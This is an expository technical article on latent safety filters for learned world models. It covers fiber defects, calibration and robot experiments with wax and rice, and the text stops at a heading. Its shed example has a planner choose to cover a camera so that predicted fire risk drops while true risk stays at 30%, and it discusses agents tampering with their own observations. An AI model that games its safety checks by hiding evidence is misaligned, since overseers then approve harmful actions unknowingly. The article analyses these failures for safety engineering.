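# Safety specifications defined on a learned world model's internal state

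## Harm defined on a learned model's internal state

A world model is a program that learns from recorded experience to predict the results of a sequence of actions. Robots and other AI systems use world models for planning. A search procedure called the planner tries many courses of action inside the model, compares the predicted results and picks the one that scores best. Some results are harmful even if they score well, so designers add a safety specification, a condition that a plan must meet to count as safe. Control engineers have traditionally written the model by hand as equations of motion, and the specification as a limit on a quantity such as distance or temperature. A learned world model summarises the present situation in a latent state, a vector of numbers that nobody designed, and may have no variable labelled "temperature". Some systems now define harm as a condition on the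 latent state.

A plan can meet a safety condition defined on a world model's internal state and still cause the harm that the condition is meant to prevent. The cause may be a model error, where the world model's prediction differs from what happens, or a specification error, where the specification's definition of harm differs from what people mean by harm. These errors require different repairs, so when an approved plan causes harm, engineers need to know which error occurred. Some failures fit neither description well.

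### How the system accepts or refuses a plan

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) uses x for the real state of the world, including the positions, speeds and temperatures of objects. The controller receives only an observation g(x), such as a camera image and readings from a robot's joints. An encoder E, usually a neural network, compresses the observation into the latent state z = E(g(x)).

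Two more parts get their information about the world only from z. The latent dynamics f predict the next latent state from the current one and an action, z′ = f(z, a). The readout p(z) estimates how likely the latent state z is to be harmful.

Suppose the planner proposes H actions, a₀ through a_{H−1}. The encoder turns the current observation into z₀. The dynamics then compute z₁ = f(z₀, a₀), z₂ = f(z₁, a₁) and so on up to z_H, without any new observations. The readout returns a risk for each of these predicted states, and the largest is the predicted risk of the plan. If it is below a threshold ε, the system accepts the plan. Otherwise it switches to a backup plan that the designers prepared in advance. The check doesn't use the real state x. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, use this rule on a robot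 arm as one form of latent safety filter, a controller that checks proposed actions against a readout and overrides the unsafe ones.

### Why designers put the specification there

An engineer can define a collision as the distance between the robot and an obstacle falling below half a metre, but spills, burns and injuries are much harder to define. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) have a robot arm lift an open bag of sweets without dropping any. They point out that even someone with full knowledge of the scene would find it extremely hard to write a function for the set of failures, let alone equations for how the arm, soft bag, sweets and table interact. Defining a spill in pixels looks no easier, since it can occur anywhere in the image and under any lighting.

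People can recognise a spill when they see one, and that is enough to train a readout. Nakamura and colleagues recorded 1,300 runs of the arm, including 150 in which it picked up the bag and spilled sweets on the table. They labelled the images by hand and trained a small network to distinguish the latent states of failed scenes from the rest. This let them specify harm by sorting examples, but the definition of "spill" then depends on the labels and on whatever the network learned from them.

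An older argument for the same design comes from the concern that an agent will tamper with its own observations. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, discussed Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau's thought experiment about a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its observations before they arrive. An agent that values good observations will use the box. Hibbard proposed defining value on the learned model of the environment instead, and gave a small example. The environment has three hidden on-off variables, and the agent sees two of them unless it overwrites its own readings. It earns a point whenever its action matches the third, which it never sees. Overwriting the readings makes the third variable harder to infer and so lowers the expected score, so the agent does not use the box. Hibbard presents this as an example and claims no general proof.

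Neither argument guarantees anything about x. Nakamura and colleagues say this of their own method, noting that the robot's assurance covers only failure "in its representation of the world".

### The covered camera

For example, a heater dries timber in a shed monitored by one camera. A planner controls the heater and a small arm that moves the boards. Its objective is to dry the timber as soon as possible, and its specification requires the predicted risk of fire to stay under 2%.

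| Plan | True fire risk | Predicted fire risk | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: low heat, slow | 1% | 1% | accepted |
| B: high heat, fast | 30% | 30% | refused |
| C: hang a cloth over the camera, then do B | 30% | 0% | accepted |

When the only available plans are A and B, the system works as intended and dries the timber slowly. Once the search finds C, the planner picks it because it is about as fast as B and apparently safer than A.

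The world model correctly predicted that the camera would show a black image without flames, and the specification's readout may well have been right about every image that anyone ever labelled. Neither is clearly at fault, so finding the error requires examining the parts separately. It can be in four places.

The observation or the encoder may lose the distinction between a harmful situation and a harmless one. Mootz and colleagues call the set of real states that the encoder maps to one latent state z the fiber of z. A readout depends only on z, so if a fiber contains both a burning shed and one that isn't burning, every readout gives the same answer for both and is wrong about at least one of them.

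The dynamics model may predict wrongly. Suppose the recorded runs contain only damp timber, and the model gives plan B a risk of 1% on a day when the boards are dry. The camera, encoder and readout all work correctly, and the readout would flag the flames as soon as they appeared. This kind of error can be detected afterwards, because the latent state the model predicted differs from the one the encoder later computes from the real image.

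The readout may miss a distinction that the latent state encodes. For example, the state's few hundred numbers may contain enough information to tell a burning shed from one that is not burning, but a readout trained on too narrow a set of examples may give no weight to the numbers that differ.

Finally, the human concept may have no definite counterpart in the model. Hibbard warned that a specification "may fail to match any structures" in what the agent learns, or may match several. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, require a world model to describe the world finely enough to express the specification, and note that "harm" is a vague predicate with contested edge cases. In the shed, a model might track heat and gas at a thousand points and have no single variable for fire. Many functions of those values give the same answer for every labelled image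 but disagree about whether a board that chars along one edge without a flame is on fire.

### Where plan C belongs

The table does not settle which of these faults produced the 0%. That depends on whether the latent state records the cloth.

Suppose the encoder processes one image at a time and learned from day and night footage. It maps every black image to the same latent state, so a burning shed behind a cloth shares a fiber with an ordinary quiet night. A better readout would not help. If a log holds 1,000 black images, 990 from quiet nights and 10 from runs of plan C, and three of those runs ended in a fire, the best estimate of the risk from that latent state is 0.3%. A perfectly calibrated readout would therefore pass plan C every time, although its true risk is 30%. Lowering the limit below 0.3% would make the system refuse black images, but it would also rule out plan A and refuse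 997 harmless situations to catch three harmful ones. Mootz and colleagues measure this trade-off on real logs. They group similar latent states and actions into cells and call the share of safe cases that lie in a cell with an unsafe one the overlap. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least that share of the safe cases to reject every recorded hazard.

In this version the model error is zero, and no other condition on the same vector would work better. The fault comes from using this specification with this encoder.

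Suppose the encoder also takes in earlier images and past actions, and that in some of the recorded runs the cloth slipped off and the camera showed flames or charred boards. To predict those later images well, a model has to carry information about the cloth and the heater setting forward in its latent state. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) makes the general point with an agent that can tape little pictures of diamonds to its own camera lens. Training a model to predict observations encourages it to represent a fact only if some possible future observation reveals that fact. If the latent state contains this information and plan C still gets 0%, the error is in the readout, because people labelled images by looking for flames and a black image shows none. This is a specification error. The obvious repair is to label the covered runs by what happened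 in the shed, provided someone went in to look. The best-known thought experiment in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) is a similar case, where the predictor represents the tampering but people cannot see it.

Hibbard's argument against self-delusion does not exclude plan C in either version. His agent avoids the delusion box because its specification already refers to the right variable in the model, but in the shed case it is uncertain whether the specification does. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions* states both requirements explicitly: the latent state has to contain the fact, and the reward function has to interpret that state correctly.

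A rule against covering the camera would stop plan C, but not a plan in which a stack of boards or steam from hot timber blocks the camera's view.

### The replacement test

If the parts can fail separately, one way to find the faulty one is to replace one part at a time with a perfect version and see whether the failure remains. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, developed this method on a system that writes captions for photographs. In that system, a detector lists objects, a language model turns the list into sentences, and a ranker chooses among the sentences. Paid workers corrected the output of one part, the researchers fed the corrected output back in, and other workers judged the new captions. Fixing the detector, which the designers had expected to matter most, brought a gain of 18%, compared with 3% for the language model and 27% for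 the ranker.

The same study reports that two parts of a system can be so entangled that fixing either one alone changes little, while fixing both helps a great deal. It also reports that a correct fix to one part can make the whole system perform worse. In one case, workers removed a computer that the detector had wrongly listed in a picture of a teddy bear with glasses. The language model assigned a low probability to a bear in glasses and generated a caption about a person.

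Nakamura and colleagues ran a coarse version of the test on a simulated car that has to steer around an obstacle. They compared a filter that used camera images and the car's heading with one that received the car's true position and heading. From 250 starting points where the car could stay safe, the image-based filter kept it safe in 240 cases and the true-state filter in 246. Both filters were trained with the same method, so the researchers attribute the gap to the world model. However, the comparison replaces the encoder, dynamics and readout together, so it does not show which of them caused the difference.

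A finer version of this test replaces only the learned dynamics. In *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, Min, Li and colleagues (2026) compared 300 candidate plans from each of 64 starting situations per task. They scored each plan twice by its distance from the goal, once using the latent state the model predicted and once using the latent state the encoder computed after the plan had run in the simulator. They then measured how well each score ranked the plans by their physical results. For one family of models, using the encoder's state raised the rank correlation from 0.464 to 0.975 on a task with a jointed arm, so most of the loss had come from prediction. The correlation rose from 0.193 to 0.631 on an object-pushing task. It stayed near zero on a block-moving task, which points to a problem with the encoder or the distance measure. These experiments tested task performance,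 with distance to the goal in place of a safety readout.

The outcome of the swap also depends on the parts that stay in place, so a single swap that fails to help is weak evidence that the replaced part was sound. *IMWM* (2026) reports that planning barely improved when the true dynamics replaced the learned ones, because the search had failed to propose good plans. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) made the same swap on a task with two rooms and a doorway. With a cost designed to follow the shape of the latent space, perfect predictions removed every remaining failure. With an ordinary straight-line distance, they lowered the success rate by 5 to 8 points, much as the corrected object list had made the caption worse.

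The test for plan C starts by running the plan in an exact simulation of the shed, encoding the resulting images and passing them to the old readout. The risk still comes out at 0%, so better dynamics alone would not have stopped the plan. The next step is to train the best readout that the latent state allows, using labels taken from the shed rather than the picture. If it returns something near 30%, the old readout was at fault. If it returns 0.3%, the latent state has lost the distinction, and the encoder is the next part to examine. Replacing the encoder also means replacing the readout, because the old readout cannot use the new encoder's vectors. Mootz and colleagues tried a similar arrangement in a navigation task. They left the world model and the planner unchanged and added a second encoder, trained only on safety labels, with its own readout. At the same limit on accepted hazards,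 it refused fewer safe actions than the two other designs they compared. A second encoder can recover details that the old one dropped from the image, such as the weave of the cloth in a picture that is not quite black, but the shed needs a heat sensor to supply information that the image never contained.

When the concept itself is unsettled, there is no perfect readout to substitute. A perfect readout for "fire" requires a decision about whether the charred board counts. Two people who disagree about this will label the images differently, and the readouts trained on their labels can each match those labels perfectly but still give different answers about whether to accept a plan.

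## A cooking robot that cannot see temperature

Overheating is easier to define than fire. Kim and colleagues had a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate and set the limit at 72°C, so a thermometer could check the labels. The safety filter let the wax overheat in 17 of 20 trials when its world model received only ordinary colour images. In a second task, a colour-only model often predicted that the arm could safely tip an opaque bottle full of rice, because the images didn't show the rice inside.

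### From a readout to a filter

A readout classifies the present latent state, but a filter has to act before the readout detects a failure, because wax keeps melting for a while after the pan leaves the hotplate. Kim and colleagues get early warning from the world model's predicted futures, using the same method that Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy used for the bag of sweets.

The readout, which roboticists call a failure classifier, turns a latent state z into a signed margin r = ℓ(z). Training pushes r above a small positive constant for images labelled safe and below the matching negative constant for images labelled as failures, so a negative r means failure. The filter then computes a safety value for each pair of latent state and action:

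Q(z, a) = min{ r, max over a′ of Q(z′, a′) }

Here z′ is the predicted next latent state. The minimum keeps the lowest margin along the trajectory, and the maximum corresponds to the robot taking the safest available action at every later step. Q(z, a) is therefore the lowest margin the robot will reach if it takes action a now and the safest actions afterwards. If Q(z, a) is negative, no later action can prevent the failure.

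Suppose the pan's margin is now 0.4. If the arm lifts the pan immediately, leftover heat lowers the margin to 0.1 before it recovers. If the arm waits one step before lifting, the margin falls to −0.1, and longer waits lower it further. Q is therefore 0.1 for lifting and −0.1 for waiting, even though the present margin is positive.

A latent state with hundreds of dimensions is too large for Q to be computed exactly, so Kim and colleagues approximate it by reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error. All the trials run inside the world model. Each starts from a short piece of recorded footage and continues for up to 16 predicted steps. The training also produces a fallback policy, which tries to pick the action with the highest Q. When the robot runs, the filter allows the ordinary controller's action if that action's Q is above a threshold ε, and otherwise switches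 to the fallback policy. Q and the fallback policy are both learned from the world model's predictions, so a bad prediction can cause errors in either.

Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) found in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* that the abrupt switch prevented spills from the bag but also stopped the arm from lifting it. The arm completed its task safely in only 38% of trials, compared with 80% when a filter made the smallest sufficient correction to each action. To make small corrections, the filter needs a value that distinguishes slightly safer actions from slightly riskier ones. A readout trained on two labels does this poorly because its margin is almost the same for every safe state and drops suddenly at the edge of failure. The method worked only after the researchers smoothed the margin with a penalty on steep changes.

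### Forbidding whatever resembles a picture

A trained readout also fixes the definition of harm in advance. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user specify the harm with a picture while the robot is in use. The encoder turns the picture into a latent state z_c, and the forbidden set consists of every latent state whose cosine similarity to z_c is high enough. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and runs from 1 for the same direction to −1 for opposite ones. During training, any recorded image can serve as the forbidden picture, so the filter needs no retraining when the user chooses a new one. In one test, an arm swept objects across a table, and the picture showed them lying between two regions for which the researchers had trained separate fixed filters. Only the adaptable filter flagged that place.

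This design assumes that distance in the latent space tracks the harm the user has in mind, but training a world model does not guarantee this. Two latent states may be close because the brush is in the same position, even though the objects are in different places. Agrawal and colleagues measured the effect on a simulated car that had to keep away from a place shown in a picture. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe states, was 0.755 with similarities taken directly from the latent space. It rose to 0.942 after they trained a small additional network, the projector, so that similarity between its output vectors matched the true distance between positions.

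A photograph of chocolates in one corner of a table could mean that the corner, the number of chocolates or the kind of chocolate is forbidden. People still had to decide which was meant, and they chose location when they labeled the data for the projector. Agrawal and colleagues list the need for such dense labels as a limitation, along with the restriction to images that the world model saw in training. The projector also cannot restore a distinction that the encoder has dropped.

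### The wax task

Kim and colleagues mounted a colour camera and an infrared camera on the arm's wrist. They recorded 180 runs in which people steered the arm to lift the pan, moving it only vertically. Each moment was automatically labelled a failure if the average brightness of the wax in the infrared image passed 0.75, which corresponds to 72°C. They then trained one world model on colour images and another on both colour and infrared images, and built a filter on each. In the trials, the ordinary controller kept the pan on the hotplate, so the wax would overheat unless the filter intervened.

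The filter lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials with infrared, but in only three with colour images alone. The colour-only filter did take over, but its fallback policy then usually left the pan where it was. The average infrared brightness when it took over was 0.587, well below the limit and below the 0.695 at which the infrared filter took over, although it varied far more between trials.

The model's prediction errors may explain this. When the researchers ran it 16 steps ahead on recorded data, the colour-only model wrongly predicted overheating in 15% of all cases and missed real overheating in 2%. In one of the false alarms, the model predicted failure even though the arm was lifting the pan. If the model predicts failure whether the arm lifts the pan or stays, Q does little to steer the fallback policy towards lifting.

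Kim and colleagues call the underlying problem an estimation gap, meaning that the observations are not enough to determine whether the system is currently violating the constraint. They reproduced it in simulation, with a car in place of the pan. The car heats up inside a hot circle and cools outside it, and the colour image shows a burn only after the car has left the circle. A filter with infrared drove the car out before it overheated. The colour-only filter stopped the car inside the circle, where it overheated but never looked burnt in the images.

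The filter gave a high safety value to stopping inside the circle because it had learned from 4,000 drives with random actions, and no car inside the circle looked burnt in any of them. A person who stopped there would be hiding the damage, but no planner in these experiments was trying to deceive anyone. Plan C in the shed won because the cloth lowered the predicted risk. The pan's controller did not search for actions that would score well, and the pan would have stayed on the hotplate whatever the model predicted.

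### What 87% accuracy leaves out

Accuracy alone can make the encoder look better than it is, because the wax is at a safe temperature in most of the recordings. Kim and colleagues trained a linear classifier to recognise overheated wax from the encoded colour images, and it was right on 87% of held-out images. But about 10% of the cases in the 16-step test were unsafe, and at that rate a program that always answers "safe" would be right 90% of the time.

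Balanced accuracy removes this advantage, since always giving the same answer scores 0.5. The classifier scored 0.626 on the colour images. If 10% of these images were also unsafe, the two figures imply that it recognised about 93% of the safe images and only 32% of the overheated ones.

Kim and colleagues also estimate the mutual information between the observation X and the safety label Y:

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

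The entropy H(Y) measures the uncertainty about the label before seeing the image, and H(Y | X) measures the uncertainty that remains afterwards. For a label that is "unsafe" 10% of the time, H(Y) is about 0.47 bits, and the constant answer removes none of it. Dividing the reduction in uncertainty, H(Y) − H(Y | X), by H(Y) gives a score from 0, when the image gives no information about the label, to 1, when it determines the label. Colour images scored 0.22, infrared images 0.80 and the two together 0.85. If 10% of labels are "unsafe", a colour image removes about 0.10 of the 0.47 bits.

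These scores are lower bounds, because a better classifier might extract more from the same encoded image. Each score is also based on a single image, whereas the world model carries information forward from earlier images and actions and could in principle record how long the pan has been over the heat. A low score is a good reason to suspect the sensor, but it doesn't prove that the latent state lacks information about temperature.

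### The rice task

Spilled rice is visible, unlike the temperature of wax. The arm tips an opaque bottle over a plate, and a spill means more than five visible grains outside the bottle. The researchers recorded 650 runs, half of them with an empty bottle, using a colour camera and a touch sensor on the gripper's finger. The ordinary controller was a learned policy that produced actions in chunks of 16 steps, and the arm carried out the first eight before the policy produced a new chunk. The filter used the threshold rule from the shed example, but the researchers disabled the filter for the first experiment so that they could see what the model predicted for chunks that caused spills.

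Over 50 trials with a full bottle, the colour-only model assigned a spill probability below 0.2 to more than half of the chunks that caused a spill. The model with touch made this mistake once.

Tests on present images would not have revealed the difference. Colour images scored 0.96 on the information scale for recognising a spill, and adding touch raised that only to 0.97. The touch sensor alone scored 0.22, no better than the colour camera's score on hot wax. It is useful because it indicates beforehand whether the bottle contains anything. Kim and colleagues call this problem a prediction gap, in which the latent state shows the failure once it has occurred but earlier observations do not allow a reliable forecast.

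Average forecasting accuracy also made the gap look small. Over all the recorded test cases, the colour-only model's 16-step forecasts were wrong 1.8% of the time and those of the model with touch 1.4%. The difference was clear only in the few cases where the two models disagreed, in which the model with touch was right about three times in four.

Missing information only partly explains forecasts as low as 0.2. Half of the recorded bottles were empty, so a well-calibrated model that cannot tell full from empty should predict a spill probability of about 0.5 for a tilt that always empties a full bottle. The right figure is lower and harder to state for tilts near the angle where rice starts to fall. Kim and colleagues describe the colour-only predictions as miscalibrated and too optimistic, which is a fault in the learned model in addition to the missing sensor.

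### Infrared during training only

The direct way to fix an estimation gap is to give the robot the missing sensor. Kim and colleagues also tried a cheaper fix for the wax. They trained a third world model that received only colour images but had to reconstruct both the colour and the infrared image from its latent state, so the finished robot needs no infrared camera.

| Wax filter | Pan lifted in 20 trials | Infrared brightness at intervention (limit 0.75) |
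|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 3 | 0.587 ± 0.303 |
| Colour input, infrared in training | 20 | 0.522 ± 0.208 |
| Colour and infrared input | 20 | 0.695 ± 0.073 |

The third model's encoder scored just 0.15 on the information scale, so training had not taught it to read temperature from colour images. Its forecasts still improved, with an F1 score (a combined measure of forecasting accuracy) of 0.943, compared with 0.899 for the colour-only model and 0.986 for the model with both inputs. The results are consistent with a model that has learned that lifting the pan reduces the danger and leaving it there increases it, but that still cannot tell how hot the wax is. As a result, the arm lifts the pan earlier than necessary and at less predictable temperatures, which is a drawback when the wax needs to melt. The researchers say that they cannot separate the effect of a better latent state from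 that of better dynamics. They also chose the best-performing version of each policy from several saved during training, so the score of 20 out of 20 may somewhat overstate how well the method works.

Extra supervision does not always add the missing information to the latent state. Mootz and colleagues trained a world model for a ball in a maze, where a block appeared in the camera images but not in the readings of the ball's position and speed. They then trained the model to predict the safety label as well. They tested this on 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, so that the same push was safe in one and hazardous in the other. The filter on the original latent state separated none of the pairs, and the extra training raised this only to 10%. A separate encoder trained on the labels alone reached 86%. Extra supervision may have worked better for the wax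 because an infrared image contains far more detail than a single safe-or-unsafe label. Each of these experiments covers one environment, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

### Setting the threshold from known failures

For the rice, Kim and colleagues kept the same world model but changed the threshold using conformal calibration, a statistical method. For each of 50 spills, they recorded the highest failure probability the model had predicted for the chunk that caused it. They were willing to let through 12% of spill-causing chunks, which, with 50 examples, puts the threshold at the sixth-lowest recorded probability. If a new spill arises in the same way as the old ones, its highest predicted probability is equally likely to fall into any of the 51 positions among the recorded ones, so it has a 6 in 51 chance, or just under 12%, of falling below the threshold.

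The threshold was 0.24 for the model with touch and 0.02 for the colour-only model. The colour-only filter had to reject any chunk with a predicted risk of 2% or more, because the model had predicted risks that low for real spills.

With a full bottle, each filter then let the arm spill in 14% of 50 trials, close to the target. With an empty bottle, when nothing could spill, the filter with touch allowed the pour in 60% of trials and the colour-only filter in 18%. Calibration can give a poor model the same rate of accepted spills as a better one, but the poor model then blocks more harmless actions.

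The guarantee depends on new spills resembling those used for calibration, and here the same controller produced both. For a controller that pours differently, someone would have to cause a new set of spills for calibration.

It is also an average over all hazards. Mootz and colleagues calibrated their maze filters to accept at most 2% of hazards, and the filter that used the world model's own latent state accepted 1.8%. But it accepted 15.3% of the hazards caused by the block, which that latent state did not record. The overall rate stayed low because the filter did better on walls, whose danger depends on the ball's known position and speed. The filter with a separate encoder accepted 2.9% of the block hazards.

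Agrawal and colleagues use the same method to decide how similar a scene must be to the forbidden picture before it counts as forbidden. Their guarantee covers the similarity measure but not the safety value that the filter computes from it by reinforcement learning. They assume the errors in that value are small.

Other filters become more cautious when the model's uncertainty is high, as in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025). Some do so when the predicted and observed latent states diverge, as in *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026). But if neither latent state encodes the temperature, the two can agree while the wax overheats.

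### Replacing the parts

The replacement test separates two faults in the wax task, the filter's poor timing and the failure to lift the pan. Even if perfect dynamics supplied the latent states that the encoder would compute from the real future colour images, the readout would still have to estimate temperature from those images, and the low information score suggests that it would often be wrong. Better dynamics alone would probably not fix the timing, which is explained by the missing sensor. The failure to lift the pan has another cause, since the third model had the same colour input as the first and scored no higher on information, yet its fallback policy lifted the pan every time. The pan stayed on the hotplate because of what the first model had learned, or failed to learn, about the effect of lifting. The comparison can't narrow this down further because the researchers retrained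 the encoder, dynamics, readout and fallback policy together.

People intended the limit to be 72°C, and the labels were based on measured temperatures, so neither fault is a specification error in the labels. Rewriting the limit or relabelling the images would not have fixed either fault.

In the rice task, perfect dynamics would remove most of the failure, because the readout almost always recognises a spill that appears in the image. Under the test, the fault is therefore in the prediction. But perfect dynamics would need information about whether the bottle is full, and the learned dynamics receive only the latent state and the action. If a full and an empty bottle look alike and have the same recorded history, they lie in one fiber and get the same forecast. More training on colour images could at best raise the forecast for a clear pour to about 50%. To do better, the robot needs the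 touch sensor or other evidence of the bottle's contents, such as its weight.

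## A latent model with no prediction error that still reports safe

The rice-pouring robot lacked a sensor and also had a miscalibrated world model. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) separates the two problems by constructing a small system with no model error. Its latent dynamics are exact and its readout always reports safe, yet the real state can become arbitrarily unsafe.

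### A system with one hidden number

The real state has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂. The encoder keeps the first and drops the second, so the latent state is z = x₁. One can picture x₁ as the opening of a valve and x₂ as the excess temperature of a reaction that heats itself, with a gauge on the valve only. With ẋ for the rate of change of x and u for the action, the equations are

ẋ₁ = u

ẋ₂ = b·x₁ + k·x₂

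The constant k is the rate at which x₂ grows by itself, or decays if k is negative. True safety is

h = (1 − x₁) − ℓ·x₂

Here ℓ is a plain constant that sets how much the hidden coordinate matters, and a negative h means harm.

Suppose the controller does nothing (u = 0), x₁ starts at 0, and ℓ and k both equal 1. Then x₁ stays at 0, so b·x₁ is also 0. If x₂ starts at 0.01, then x₂ = 0.01·eᵗ and h = 1 − 0.01·eᵗ. Harm begins when h reaches 0, at t = ln 100, or about 4.6.

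| Time | Latent state z | Readout 1 − z | Hidden x₂ | True safety h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| ln 100 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 4.03 | −3.03 |

The latent dynamics predict that z changes at rate u, which is exactly what happens, so the model error is zero at every moment.

### Why no monitor can detect the failure

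If the system instead starts with x₂ at exactly 0, nothing grows and h stays at 1. This safe run and the run in the table have the same latent state and the same action at every moment. Any function of the latent states and actions so far therefore returns the same answer for both runs, and after t = 4.6 that answer is wrong for one of them.

The same argument rules out a finite lower bound on safety. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian define a certificate as a function φ(z) that never exceeds the true safety h of any reachable state with latent state z. Among reachable states with z = 0, h has no lower limit because x₂ keeps growing, so no finite value of φ(0) meets this definition.

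Monitoring model error doesn't catch this problem either. Cao and Bansal's filter uses the lowest safety value within a ball around the next predicted latent state. The ball's radius is based on recent distances between predicted and observed states. In one simulation, a car drove over a slippery patch that made it 1.5 times as fast as in training. The measured error rose as the car entered the patch, and the filter steered it away from an obstacle that cars with older filters hit. In the two-coordinate system, every measured distance is zero, so the ball shrinks to a point and the filter adds no caution.

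In the replacement test, this failure goes away only with an encoder that keeps x₂. The latent dynamics are already perfect, so the failure is not a model error. A better readout would not help, because every readout gets the same input in the safe run and the harmful one. The definition of harm, h, is already what people intended.

### Hidden changes that do less damage

The impossibility depends on three conditions, which are that x₂ leaves no trace in z, grows without limit, and lowers h without limit. The first condition fails if x₂ slightly affects the valve, so that ẋ₁ = u + c·x₂. The hidden value can then be computed as (ẋ₁ − u)/c, but this estimate is very sensitive to noise when c is small. If c is 0.01, an error of 0.001 in the measured rate becomes an error of 0.1 in x₂.

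If x₂ decays instead of growing, it stays bounded, and a large enough safety margin covers it. A margin also works if x₂ grows but the harm levels off. For example, replacing x₂ in the formula for h with tanh(x₂), which never exceeds 1, gives h ≥ (1 − z) − ℓ. With ℓ = 0.5, keeping z at or below 0.5 then guarantees safety for every value of x₂.

The problem also appears with a cart that balances a pole on a track extending 2 metres each way from its centre. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian gave the controller an encoder that keeps only the pole's angle and angular speed. Without friction, the pole's motion depends on these two quantities and the force on the cart, but not on the cart's position. They simulated two runs with the pole in the same starting position. One cart started at rest in the centre, and the other started 1.5 metres from the centre, moving outwards. The latent states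 were identical throughout, but the carts ran off opposite ends of the track, the first after 9.0 seconds and the second after 1.8.

### Can ordinary training produce such an encoder?

The researchers chose these encoders by hand, so the examples don't show whether training would ever produce one. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (Toso, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) shows that a common training objective permits such encoders. JEPA world models learn to predict the next latent state instead of the next image. An encoder that mapped every observation to the same vector would make this prediction trivial, so the objective includes a second term that rewards spread-out latent states.

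Toso and colleagues split a linear system into modes, patterns of motion that each grow or shrink at their own rate. They construct an encoder that drops every growing mode and keeps the shrinking ones. The shrinking modes evolve independently of the others, so a predictor can forecast them exactly, and rescaling them gives the spread that the objective requires. Both parts of the objective therefore reach their minimum. This proves that training can end at such an encoder, but not that it usually does.

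To fix this, they train the model to reconstruct the actions from the first and last latent states of a sequence. In a linear system, perfect reconstruction forces the encoder to keep every direction that the actions can reach. On a simulated cart and pole observed through images, a simple feedback controller designed from the latent model succeeded in none of ten trials with the standard objective and in all ten with action reconstruction.

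However, planners that searched over action sequences balanced the pole in 90 to 100% of trials even with the standard objective. Toso and colleagues conclude that those latent states retained enough information for planning, and that the simple controller failed because it relied on a poor local approximation of the dynamics. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that real training discards growing modes. The remedy, an action-reconstruction objective, also does little to make the encoder keep information about things that actions cannot change. The maze world model from the previous section was trained with this objective, and its encoder still discarded information about the block, which the ball cannot move.

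### Carrying a guarantee from the latent state to the real one

A guarantee about latent states can still hold for the real system under the right conditions. The usual tool is a barrier function φ, which is positive in the region where the system should stay. The controller must keep φ from falling faster than αφ, where α is a chosen rate. The permitted rate of fall shrinks to zero as φ does, so the system does not cross the boundary.

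In a learned model, this holds only for predicted motion. Let γ be the largest difference between the predicted and real rates of change of z, and L the largest change in φ per unit of distance in the latent space. Model error can then make φ fall up to L·γ faster than planned. Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* that φ still stays above −L·γ/α if it starts above that value.

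To ensure that the real states are safe, they require every latent state in that slightly larger region to have an entirely safe fiber. A single unsafe real state therefore rules out its latent state, along with any safe real states that share it.

The paper illustrates the theorem with two vehicles that must stay at least 4.5 units apart. The encoder keeps their relative position and the controlled vehicle's heading, and the latent model leaves out a disturbance of up to 1 unit of speed. With L = 1 and α = 2, the margin is 0.5, so the controller uses a minimum distance of 5. In the simulation, the disturbance always pushed the vehicles together, and the controlled vehicle reached its goal without coming closer than 4.5 units to the other. The requirement on fibers adds no restriction here, because all states with the same relative position have the same distance between the vehicles.

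In the system with hidden x₂, every fiber contains an unsafe state, so no latent state meets the requirement. The theorem of Lutkus and colleagues is still true, but it does not apply here, even with γ = 0.

### The fiber defect

Requiring every state on a fiber to be safe gives only a yes or a no. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian measure how much safety varies along the fiber. For each latent state z they choose a reference state x_z on its fiber, and define the fiber defect as

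D(z) = the largest value of h(x_z) − h(x) over reachable states x on the fiber

The defect of a fiber is the furthest that true safety can fall below the reference while the latent state stays the same. States safer than the reference do not count toward it. Let σ be the model-error margin L·γ/α, and let D be the largest defect on any reachable fiber. Their theorem shows that true safety never falls below −(σ + D).

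The bound requires three conditions. The controller must satisfy the barrier rule on the latent model, with finite L and γ, which keeps φ at or above −σ. The barrier must not overstate safety at the reference state, meaning φ(z) ≤ h(x_z). D must be finite. The real state is at most D less safe than the reference, the reference is at least as safe as φ(z), and φ(z) is at least −σ, so the real state's safety value is at least −σ − D.

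Suppose ℓ = 0.5, b = 1 and x₁ stays at 0.5, while x₂ starts between −0.5 and 0.8 and decays at rate 0.8. The readout φ = 1 − z gives 0.5, which is the true safety of the reference state with x₂ = 0. The highest value x₂ can reach is 0.8, so the defect is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and true safety is at least 0.1. If the decay rate is 0.25 instead, the constant push from x₁ drives x₂ towards 2. The defect becomes 1 and true safety falls towards −0.5, but the readout is still 0.5. As the decay rate approaches zero, the defect grows without limit.

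The general bound −(σ + D) is negative, so it only limits how bad the harm can get. To guarantee safety, the designer has to build the margin into the barrier, for example by replacing φ with φ − (σ + D), and then check that the controller can still satisfy the rule at the new boundary. The controller may be unable to do so even if it could satisfy the rule at the old boundary.

### When the defect stays finite

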